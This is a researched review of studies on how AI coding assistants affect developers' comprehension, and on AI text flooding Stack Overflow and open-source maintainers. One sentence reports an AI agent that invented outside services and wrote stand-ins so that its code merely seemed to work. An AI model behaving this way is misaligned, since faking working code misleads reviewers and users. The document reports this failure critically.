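Developers also need to know the particular program they are working on. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly gave some students a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code, gave only short general examples and refused to do the task for them. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, so the experiment compares having AI write the code with writing it yourself with a little AI help.

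The agent users' games met more of the requirements and took less time to build. The students then took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code, in which they could see only the snippets included in the questions.

| Question about the student's own code | Right, agent users | Right, chatbot users | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in it? | 59% | 96% | < 0.001 |
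| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.916 |

Overall, the agent users did much worse (d above 0.80, p < 0.002), but the size of the gap depended heavily on the question. When they had to pick their own code out of two versions, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but developers rarely need to remember which of two equivalent versions is in a file. The gap on questions about the purpose of a part of the code matters more, because someone who doesn't know what the code is for can't judge whether it does its job.

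The two groups did equally well on the questions about the effects of a change, which are probably closest to reviewing a change at work. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved even though they didn't know the code.

The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, this time with only the restricted chatbot available to everyone. The former agent users did not do significantly better or worse than the others. In the researchers' summary model, they met about 4 percentage points more of the requirements, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 16 points fewer to 24 more.

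Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancel out. Agent users started the second task with better code but understood it less. The researchers' statistical model is consistent with this explanation but can't prove it, because they assigned students to tools at random but not to levels of understanding. Other differences between students could explain part of the link between understanding the code and extending it.

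Students who reviewed the agent's work more carefully understood it better. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes automatically by sending another request. But the careful reviewers had done better on a test of web programming before the task (71% compared with 60%), so their prior knowledge may explain both the careful reviewing and the higher scores.

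Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, but still preferred the agent. For future tasks, even the chatbot users preferred an agent, rating it 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot they had just used 2.7. One student saw little point in learning to build something that AI could build. If other developers feel the same way, telling them they will understand less probably won't change which tool they choose.

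### Finding planted faults

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether people are better at finding faults in code they wrote themselves. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java alone, wrote another with a chatbot running Qwen3-32B, and read the description of a third task without solving it. Because everyone did all three, differences in ability between people largely cancel out.

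The researchers then planted four small faults in each program the participant had produced, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition. They planted five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants didn't know beforehand that they would have to look for faults.

| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
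| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per fault found, adjusted | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Oertel and colleagues summarise this as finding 11% more faults in self-written code, in 20% less time. Both figures are relative; in absolute terms, the share of faults found was 8.5 percentage points higher, or about one extra fault for every three programs.

The researchers combined the two differences into one measure, time per fault, rather than testing each separately, and adjusted for the task, its order and people's experience. On that measure, the advantage of self-written code was barely significant (p = 0.043) and could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 38%. The difference between code written with AI and unseen code was much clearer (p < 0.001), so people did learn something from writing requests and fitting the replies into a program.

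Memory accounts for part of the result. Participants said they recognised 59.3% of the faults they found in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in code written with AI. Remembering the original helped because the code was correct until the researchers changed it. If an AI system had made the error, the developer would remember the faulty version, which wouldn't expose the error. The experiment may therefore be better at showing how quickly people notice later damage to a program than how well they catch an AI's own mistakes.

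### Cognitive debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to taking on debt, because it saves time at first but can slow down later work. Some researchers now use "cognitive debt" for a similar problem with people's understanding of software. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses the term for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its software. Oertel and colleagues apply it to individuals, who have a debt when they don't understand a program well enough for a particular task. A developer who understands a program well enough to change the colour of a button, but not to fix its payment system, has a debt only for the second task.

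Other researchers use the same term for a decline in people's mental engagement or skills. That is a separate claim, since even a capable programmer may not understand a program they have never read.

The experiment by Oertel and colleagues gives a rough idea of the trade-off in a small case. With AI, participants wrote their programs in 14 minutes 31 seconds on average, compared with 24 minutes 41 seconds without. The later search for faults took 30 seconds longer, which still left a saving of nearly ten minutes. But people missed 20% of the faults instead of 11.5%, and a fault in a working product can do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

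Each program was also a single function, and participants returned to it in the same session. In the interviews, ten people said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One had stopped when the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self". It is unknown how large that problem becomes in a big program after several months.

### Experiments that found no clear difference

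White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, gave 20 students six pieces of Java code to read, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, the students could ask Google's Gemini about the code. After each piece, they answered four multiple-choice questions without AI, with the code still on the screen. They averaged 3.22 right answers after using AI and 3.23 without it (p = 0.982).

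This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Students got all four questions right on 50% of the pieces they read with AI and 58% of those they read without it. So many perfect scores left little room for AI to improve the results. The quiz may also have missed a loss in understanding, because a student could understand less and still answer every question correctly.

The experiment did find a difference in effort. During the tasks, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower responses mean the main task is taking up more attention. Responses were 11.2% slower when students had AI, and still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when they no longer had AI. The students' own ratings of their workload did not differ significantly.

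White and colleagues suspect that AI had left the students with a weaker grasp of the code, which made the quiz take more effort. They also accept that extra effort can mean deeper engagement. Since the quiz scores were the same, the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 graduate students who added features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on a feature without AI and then up to 30 minutes on a similar one with GitHub Copilot. With Copilot they passed 7.2 of 13 tests on average, up from 4.2, and finished the first part in half the time. Their comprehension scores were 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

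Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they knew the application by the second task. That should have raised their scores, which may have hidden some harm from Copilot. With only 15 people, the study could also have missed a fairly large difference.

One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but got only 5 of the 15 comprehension points. Across the group, the number of tests passed was not significantly correlated with comprehension. A teacher or manager who judges understanding by whether the code works could be badly misled. On average, the eight students with the highest comprehension scores went back to look at code 10.8 times after writing it, while the other seven did so 2.3 times. Going back may have helped them understand the code, or stronger programmers may do it more often.

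*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to a new employee's first assignment. The researchers asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop with more than 240 files. Some could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, while the others had only ordinary web resources. All the students then added a login feature without outside help. After each task, they sketched how the system fitted together and answered questions about it. Oertel and colleagues summarise the result as no major difference in comprehension between the two groups.

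Alakmeh and colleagues argue that this average hides large differences between people. They describe self-sufficient developers, who understood the system and made the changes themselves, and others who understood it and planned the work but relied on AI to carry it out. "AI-steered" developers finished quickly with AI but understood little and struggled without it. The researchers developed these types from the same sessions they then used to compare them, so the types describe this group better than they predict who will struggle elsewhere.

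### What could explain the different results

Chance may explain some of the disagreement. The three experiments that found no clear difference had only 15 to 21 participants each, too few to rule out a moderate loss of understanding. They also differ from the others in what AI did. White and colleagues used AI to explain existing code, and students had to spend at least two and a half minutes on each piece before moving on. In Balepur and colleagues' study, people using an agent could finish the whole game without reading any of its code.

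The studies also tested different knowledge. Balepur and colleagues asked about code that the agent had just written, whereas Qiao and colleagues asked mainly about the existing application. AI may reduce people's knowledge of the new code more than their knowledge of the surrounding program. Difficulty also matters. Qiao's students passed only about a third of the tests without Copilot and got about half the comprehension points, so they may not have had much understanding to lose.

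People may also learn more if they expect a test. Oertel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people did worse on a surprise memory test after handing part of a task to a device. The harm almost disappeared when people knew about the test in advance. Students in the studies by White and by Qiao had already taken one comprehension test before some or all of their work with AI, so they could guess that another was coming, unlike the students in Balepur and colleagues' study. A developer who expects to maintain a program for years may learn more from AI-written code than one who expects never to see it again.

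The most consistent pattern is that people did worse when they handed more of the work to AI. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the people who left the coding to the assistant scored low. Oertel and colleagues found that people took longer to find each fault when more of their program came straight from the chatbot and when they had copied more of the task description into their requests. Both findings are correlations. Balepur and colleagues' randomised comparison supports this pattern, because both groups had AI and differed mainly in whether it wrote the program for them. Together, the experiments give good evidence that people learn less about code when AI writes it for them, but much weaker evidence that AI harms understanding when people use it for explanations and do the work themselves.

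### Skills people already had

The longest of these sessions took about two and a half hours. The experiments measured what people failed to learn in that time, not whether they lost skills they already had. A test of skill loss would have to measure the same ability before and after a period of regular AI use.

The best-known study of this kind comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those performed without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000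 colonoscopies.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations (226 of 795) before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If AI caused the drop, doctors who had become used to the system were missing adenomas they would once have found.

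The study was observational, however, and had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. The clinics also carried out more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI, up from 795), so tired or hurried doctors could account for some of the fall. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but become less attentive when the markings were missing. In that case, more attention or a little practice might quickly restore their performance.

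Programming has no routine measure like the share of colonoscopies that find an adenoma. A comparable study would have experienced developers check faulty code without AI, then have some work with agents for several months and others work without them, and then test everyone again. Until researchers do this, the colonoscopy study is a reason to take possible skill loss among developers seriously, but it is weak evidence of how large that loss would be.

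## What has happened to public question-and-answer sites

Some people now post AI-written text on public question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, which gives the volunteers there more to check. Many others ask an AI system in private instead, so the volunteers never see their questions.

### The ban of December 2022

Within days of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, people began pasting its answers into Stack Overflow. By Monday, December 5, they had posted thousands, and the moderators who were on the site that weekend banned the practice. Moderators are volunteers who can delete posts and suspend users.

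Stack Overflow's *Temporary policy* (2022) justifies the ban on ChatGPT answers mainly by the effort needed to check them. The answers were often wrong but looked as if they might be good, and finding out that one was wrong often took a detailed reading by someone who knew the subject. They were also very easy to produce, and many of the people posting them lacked the expertise or the will to check them first. According to the policy, the number of these answers had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure".

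The moderators gave no measured error rate, but Kabir and colleagues later found a rate of 52% for GPT-3.5, which supports the moderators' judgement. Even with a more accurate model, checking an answer would still take longer than posting one. If pasting an answer takes one minute and checking it takes ten, someone who pastes answers for an hour creates ten hours of work for experts. If half the answers are wrong, the experts spend 20 minutes for each error they find. If only a tenth are wrong, they spend 100 minutes, because they still have to check every answer. Before ChatGPT, the effort of writing kept the number of answers down, and a person who wrote a detailed answer about databases usually knew something about them.

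Checking each post took so long that the moderators decided instead to suspend users who kept posting ChatGPT's text, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". This meant losing some correct answers to save the time needed to find the wrong ones.

By July 2026 the ban was no longer temporary. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) forbids all use of generative AI in posts, even to reword the user's own answer. Other sites in the network can set their own rules, but where they allow AI text, users must credit it as not their own work. The policy still argues that AI systems give correct answers too rarely, but it cites no figures for current models. A better argument today may be that people can ask a chatbot themselves, so a pasted answer adds little unless the poster has checked it.

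*Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a forum on Reddit, to examine the ban's effects. After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer and more complex relative to those on Reddit, and they received more upvotes. But users posted fewer questions and answers, and a supplementary analysis suggests that fewer people contributed for the first time.

These results are hard to interpret because the ban came only five days after ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT drew more people away from Stack Overflow than from the Reddit forum, the loss would look like an effect of the ban. The researchers also ran an experiment with 440 people, in which contributors made more effort to show their knowledge when a site restricted AI text. This supports the finding about how answers changed, but is weaker evidence about why people left.

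### Detectors and the moderators' strike

To enforce the ban, moderators had to decide which posts came from an AI system. Some software is meant to detect this from patterns in the text. In 2023 the company behind Stack Overflow tested such detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. According to the company's policy on Meta Stack Exchange, the detectors wrongly attributed 32% of these posts to GPT, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points.

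A false alarm rate of 32% makes a detector almost useless as proof. If 10 of 100 posts are AI-written and the detector catches all of them, it will also flag about 29 of the 90 human posts, so roughly three-quarters of the accusations would be false.

On May 29, 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop relying on detectors and to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general. DevClass reports that the instruction reached them through pinned chat messages on a public holiday. Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, told IT Brew that the use of detectors had coincided with a sharp rise in suspensions of people who had posted little or nothing before (*stack overflow moderators strike after being told to let the chatgpt flow*, 2023). Beaudette believed that innocent newcomers were losing their accounts, and he may be right, but suspensions could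 also have risen because many newcomers were posting ChatGPT's answers, as the moderators had described in December.

Moderators went on strike at the start of June. The OECD's *Stack Overflow Moderators Strike Over AI-Generated Content Policy* (2023) records their complaint that the new rules would let inaccurate and plagiarised AI text spread. Many did not dispute that detectors were unreliable, but said they combined several kinds of evidence, which should produce fewer false alarms than a detector alone.

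That is right if the kinds of evidence are independent. In the example above, suppose moderators also require a second sign that appears in 10% of human posts. Only about 3 of the 90 human posts would then meet both conditions, compared with 29 that meet the first alone. But a formal, carefully structured style could both set off the detector and make a moderator suspicious, in which case the second sign would remove far fewer mistakes. The company suspected that the moderators' methods were already biased for or against people from particular countries.

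The two sides also described the size of the strike differently. Beaudette said that a small number of moderators, 22%, were on strike. A striking moderator told IT Brew that the 127 strikers made up most or all of the network's most active teams. Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* reports that 15 of 24 moderators were on strike, apparently counting only Stack Overflow itself. These figures can all be true, because the network includes many small sites with little to moderate. The strikers also switched off SmokeDetector, a tool that finds spam.

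The strike ended on August 2, 2023, after negotiations. Under the agreement, moderators and the company would sort possible signs of AI writing by strength, and some would justify only suspicion, not deletion. The moderators asked the company to keep at least some signs secret, presumably so that people posting AI text couldn't learn to avoid them.

AI was only part of the dispute. The blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who read 2,070 messages about the strike and interviewed 14 people. They concluded that trust had been declining for years as the company moved from discussing decisions with its volunteers to announcing them.

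No agreement could make AI text easier to recognize. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of Reddit's moderators, cites earlier research in which people could not reliably tell AI text from human text and looked for misleading signs. So nobody knows how much AI text remains on Stack Overflow despite the ban.

### The same imbalance in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use, and outsiders can propose changes or report faults. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide how to handle each one. AI has made it much easier to write a proposal or report that looks serious, but maintainers still have to check whether it is.

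The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people to find security holes through a bug bounty programme. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) report that the project closed the programme after AI-generated reports used up its maintainers' time without producing valid findings. Log4j 2, a logging library, and the game engine Godot had similar trouble with AI-written contributions.

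Bug bounties are particularly exposed to this problem. A 1% chance of a reward rarely justifies spending two days on a report, but if an AI system can write one in two minutes, that chance may be worth taking a hundred times. Maintainers can't safely ignore the reports, because one might describe a real vulnerability. Ending the payments removes the incentive to submit reports that are probably wrong, but it also removes the reward for careful work.

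On Stack Overflow, a wrong AI-written answer does the most harm when nobody notices the error. A false security report can do harm even when the maintainers catch it, because checking it takes up their time. The formula for undetected errors leaves out this harm.

Baltes and colleagues studied how developers talk about the problem. In September 2025 they searched Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News for "ai slop", meaning low-quality AI content produced in quantity, and collected 1,154 posts. Claude Code, an AI tool, proposed labels for the themes in each post, and one researcher checked every label and changed 234.

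Reviewers complained most about work that had shifted onto them. One team reported 30 proposed changes a day for six reviewers. One reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". In one case, an AI agent invented outside services and wrote stand-ins for them, so the code seemed to work. Developers also reported tutorials and documentation that left out essential steps or used nonexistent parts of a library.

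The researchers compare the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains from using a shared resource but everyone suffers when it is depleted. Here the shared resource is reviewers' attention. People who submit unchecked code save themselves time, but reviewers then have to spend time checking it.

The study shows which kinds of problems developers report, but not how common they are. Its search for "ai slop" found people who already disliked what they were describing, and missed anyone who had used AI without trouble or complained in other words. The posts are also from 2025, so some of the failures may be rarer with current models. The closure of curl's programme is firmer evidence, because the project gave up something it had presumably found useful.

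### How many questions people still ask

The decline in new questions on Stack Overflow is much easier to measure than AI text. The company's Data Explorer lets anyone search a copy of the site's database. PPC Land (2026), a news site about online marketing, reports the following yearly totals from it:

| Year | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 181,994 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | 156,338 |
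| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 154,605 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,356 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 65,709 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,221 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,082 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 | 1,760 |

The monthly number of questions peaked at 207,204 in March 2014. It fell to 17,938 in December 2024, 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026, 99.3% below the peak. The total for the first seven months of 2026 was about the same as for two average days in 2016.

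These figures count only questions that were still on the site when someone ran the search, and exclude deleted questions, answers, comments and visits. Deletion also explains some of the conflicting figures. For July 2026, the Data Explorer gave 1,442 in a copy of the database from early August. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article from August 15, gives 1,304. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* gives 1,346, counted through another official channel. Users and moderators had probably removed some of July's questions in the meantime.

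Other figures are further off. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) gave a monthly total of about 300 early in the year. The Data Explorer later showed 2,910 for January, or about 94 a day, so the 300 probably covered only the first three days of the month. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) gives 2,640 for January and a peak of more than 250,000. The higher peak may include questions that users or moderators later deleted. *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* (jpluimers, 2026) shows that a different search can count these. Despite their differences, all these sources show a steep decline.

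July's total was 34% higher than June's 1,076, but one month's increase is not enough to show that the decline has stopped. The newest month's count is also always a little too high, because people have had less time to delete its questions.

### Comparing Stack Overflow with less affected sites

A fall after ChatGPT's release could have had another cause. To test whether ChatGPT was responsible, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that were less likely to lose users to ChatGPT. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were Mathematics, for university-level questions, and MathOverflow, for research-level ones. The free version of ChatGPT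 was then poor at maths.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. It measures how much one group changed and subtracts the change in a comparison group, which stands in for what would have happened anyway. They fitted this equation to the number of posts on each site in each week from January 2022 to May 2023:

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × treated + error

The site effect accounts for some sites always being busier than others, and the week effect accounts for holidays and other events that affect all the sites. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change on Stack Overflow.

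Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about a third in six months, from around 60,000 to 40,000. If posts on the other sites fell by 11% over the same period (a figure chosen for illustration), Stack Overflow's posts would have fallen by about 25% relative to theirs (0.67 / 0.89 ≈ 0.75).

The estimated effect was 15% fewer posts on average over the six months (β = −0.163, and 1 − e^−0.163 ≈ 0.15), with a plausible range of about 5% to 24%. The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. The moderators' strike can't explain the effect, because the data end before the strike began.

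"Posts" here means questions and answers together. Questions alone fell by 10% on average, but the evidence for that fall is weaker, since the plausible range runs from a 20% fall to a 1% rise. People who cite the study as showing 25% fewer questions are misreading it.

The method works only if activity on the five sites would have followed similar trends without ChatGPT. It did before ChatGPT's release, and the results held when the researchers allowed for different long-term trends or left out the Russian and Chinese sites. Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, which would have reduced activity on the comparison sites and made the effect look smaller, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound. The December 2022 ban is harder to rule out as a partial cause because it began almost at the same time as ChatGPT's release. But a ban should have had much of its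 effect immediately, whereas the fall grew over several months.

Posts on Stack Overflow fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript. The more projects a language had on GitHub, the larger the fall tended to be (a correlation of −0.45). Models have more training text about popular languages, so this pattern fits the idea that people left where ChatGPT could help them most. A general dislike of Stack Overflow would not obviously produce it.

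### Whether the lost posts were any good

To test whether ChatGPT had replaced only poor questions, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at each post's votes five weeks after it appeared, counting a positive score as good and a negative one as bad. The shares of good and bad posts hardly changed, apart from a brief rise in good questions. The site therefore seems to have lost good and bad posts at similar rates, so it lost many good ones.

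Votes are an imperfect measure of quality, as the researchers acknowledge. Questions could have become harder, for example, without receiving more votes.

Users with some experience cut back more than newcomers. Compared with the other sites, posts fell by about 8% among first-time posters, 22% among users with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and 15% among those with more than 100. Users with more than ten earlier posts cut back more on answers than on questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering became less rewarding as fewer people were there to see the answers. The drop in answers is a bad sign for error detection, because the people who answer are often the ones who would notice a mistake in someone else's answer.

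Other researchers disagree about newcomers. Burtch and colleagues used a different method and found a similar overall fall, of about 20% within 15 weeks, but a sharp drop in posts by new users. Du and colleagues followed newcomers for longer in a 2026 study of seven Stack Exchange sites. According to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by almost half on the sites where AI answers best, while committed regulars hardly changed. Newcomers may therefore still have arrived in 2023 but stayed for less time.

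The finding about quality is also more than three years old. *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) reports later research that links the arrival of AI to experts leaving and quality falling. A site's quality could hold up after it loses a quarter of its posts but decline by the time it has lost 99% of its new questions.

### Routine questions and new combinations

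Neha Sharma of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University asked which questions people stopped posting. They analysed about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. Users label questions with tags such as "javascript" or "sorting", and Sharma and Li called a question novel if its tags had never appeared together before.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month, after ChatGPT's release. Novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, and after seven months made up 40.9% of all questions, their highest share between 2020 and 2023. Sharma and Li call this selective substitution, because people took routine problems to AI and unfamiliar ones to other people.

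The fall in routine questions alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of the rise in the share of novel questions. Judging from the percentages and monthly figures, people had been asking about 79,600 routine and 42,900 novel questions a month, so 35% were novel. Applying the changes in both kinds of question raises that share to about 39%.

Tags are also only a rough guide to whether a problem is new. Someone asking how to sort scores in JavaScript, a very common problem, might also tag a little-known game library and a database, which could make the combination unique. A question about a new fault in a popular tool might have only familiar tags. But questions should have been misclassified in these ways before ChatGPT too, so such errors don't easily explain why the share changed.

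In 2023 this pattern was fairly reassuring. Kabir and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 made more errors on questions that few people had viewed, so the questions that stayed public were probably the ones where a human answer was most useful. That division has not lasted. In July 2026 the site received 1,442 questions. Even if all of them were novel, that is about 97% fewer novel questions than people asked each month before ChatGPT.

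### Causes older than ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was declining before ChatGPT. The number of new questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* dates the sustained fall to March 2018. In April 2018, Jay Hanlon, a company executive, wrote that too many people experienced the site as "a hostile or elitist place".

The site's founders designed it to be strictly moderated because they wanted each page to stay useful for years. Users closed questions that were vague or repeated an earlier one, which kept the collection tidy but drove some people away. A newcomer might find a question closed within minutes as a duplicate of an eight-year-old one about a slightly different problem. PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users, of which 49% met an obstacle such as closure, no reply or an unexplained negative score.

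The sites may also have received fewer new questions because they had already answered so many. A site that keeps one good answer to each question should need fewer new questions over time, unless programming changes faster than people can write about it. According to jpluimers, people had already asked most of the basic questions, and few new languages had become popular. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* notes that developers could also turn to video, or to programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking was less intimidating.

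These causes explain a slow decline much better than the collapse that followed. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year. If that had continued, people would have asked roughly 820,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. This projection is uncertain, and the pandemic had raised the figure for 2020. But the yearly fall grew from 41% in 2023 to 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, and no known change in moderation was that large.

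The older causes may still have strengthened the effect of AI. People who had put up with closed questions and sharp comments for lack of an alternative could leave once they had one. Vincent Schmalbach, a developer interviewed by ITPro, accepted that moderation had long been a problem but thought AI had "killed" the site. If both played a part, their shares can't be measured exactly.

### The company's reply

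In October 2026 Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community argued, in a published reply called "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated", that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces a long extract. AI companies use the site's answers to train and improve their models, so a developer who asks a chatbot may get something a person once wrote on Stack Overflow. The company also sells Stack Internal, a private version for organisations, and is testing a service where AI agents share solutions and check each other's.

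Much of this is fair. The public archive still contains about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and the number of questions asked doesn't show how many people read them. But the company can be healthy and the archive large while very little new checking happens in public. Nothing in the extract contradicts the fall in questions. A private company's staff can correct an answer in Stack Internal, but outsiders won't see the correction. And when an old public answer goes out of date, readers may not know unless someone familiar with the current software says so on the page.

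The reply also relies on the 2026 Developer Survey, in which 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Others said they now ask more advanced ones. Another 16% visit more often to check the sources of AI answers, though Stack Overflow notes that this is lower than in 2025. (The groups can overlap, since someone can visit less for simple questions and more to check AI.)

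The 16% shows that some developers still use human answers as a second opinion. The share who do so may be higher, because the figure leaves out people who check as often as before. But the survey probably includes too many frequent users of the site to represent developers in general. When a developer compares an AI answer with an old page and leaves without commenting, nobody else benefits from the check.

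### When nobody else sees the answer

Some of the missing questions are still asked in public, but elsewhere. Schmalbach now reads discussions on GitHub, where software maintainers often answer questions themselves. Several people still see any mistake made there. People also read conversations in Discord or Telegram groups, but these are usually harder to find later. When someone asks a question only in a private chat with an AI system, no one else reads the exchange.

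The difference grows with the number of people who have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 developers want to sort scores in JavaScript, and each has a 20% chance of noticing that `scores.sort()` is wrong. If an AI system gives each of them that line in private, about 800 will use it.

Now suppose they all find the wrong line on one public page instead. Each visitor still has a 20% chance of noticing the mistake, but only one in 20 of those who notice it posts a comment, so each has a 1% chance of posting a correction. On average, the first correction comes from about the hundredth visitor, after about 80 people have used the wrong line. If every later visitor reads the correction, the total stays at about 80.

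This example overstates the public page's advantage. Some visitors don't read comments, and an obscure page may have too few visitors for one of them to be likely to correct the mistake. In Kabir and colleagues' sample, the least viewed questions had been seen 42 times on average. If each visitor has a 1% chance of posting a correction, the chance that any of 42 people does so is only 34%. The example is also unfair to AI, because a model may give some of the 1,000 developers the right answer, and the company that makes it may fix the mistake in a later version.

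A second reader can also add information the asker didn't know to ask for. People often noted under old Stack Overflow answers that a command behaved differently in another version of the software. Such notes help even people whose own test of the command would have passed, because they describe a situation those people haven't met yet.

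## How less public knowledge could affect later answers

AI companies train models partly on public questions and answers, so if people post fewer of them, later models could give worse answers. People could also have less knowledge to judge those answers with. Either effect would probably take years to show, because old knowledge stays useful for a while.

### Why the damage would appear slowly

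Suppose public knowledge about programming loses 10% of its value each year as software changes. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The stock of knowledge then follows a simple rule:

next year's stock = 0.9 × this year's stock + new contributions

If people contribute 10 units a year, the stock settles at 100, where the yearly loss equals the contributions. If they contribute 2 units, it settles at 20. When contributions drop suddenly from 10 to 2, the stock takes decades to get there:

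| Years after the drop | Stock of knowledge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 92 |
| 5 | 67 |
| 10 | 48 |
| 20 | 30 |

In the first year, contributions are down by 80% but the stock is down by only 8%, so a test covering all kinds of software would show little change. Someone asking how to sort a list in JavaScript would notice no difference. But new topics are affected immediately, because a library released after the drop gets a fifth of the contributions it would once have had and has no older answers to make up for the loss.

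This rule treats contributions as fixed. In practice, people may contribute less as AI improves, or as they come to know less themselves.

### A theory of general and specific knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical theory of this feedback. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how JavaScript's `sort` command works, from context-specific knowledge, such as which list in a developer's own program is in the wrong order. People who work on a problem learn some of both. In one of the paper's examples, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gains mostly from repairing their own system, while a clear explanation on Stack Overflow would mostly help others.

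In the theory, each person chooses how much effort to put into learning. Effort gives them information about their own situation and adds a little to a shared pool of general knowledge. One person's addition is too small to benefit that person noticeably, so people ignore it when they decide how much to learn. AI gives them information about their own situation without effort and adds nothing to the pool.

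The theory measures knowledge by its precision, which is higher when estimates tend to be closer to the truth. X is the precision of general knowledge and Y that of context-specific knowledge:

Y = prior knowledge + λ₁e + A

A is the accuracy of the AI's advice, and λ₁ is how much a person learns about their own situation from each unit of effort. Apart from a constant, the person's expected payoff is:

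payoff = v₁G(X) + v₂G(X)G(Y) − e^α/α

G is the chance that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to be useful. General knowledge has value v₁ alone, which may be zero, and more when combined with context-specific knowledge (v₂). The last term is the amount subtracted for effort, with α greater than 1. Because the payoff has no separate term for G(Y), advice about someone's own situation is worthless if they lack the general knowledge to apply it.

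The shared pool changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ₂Ne) + D

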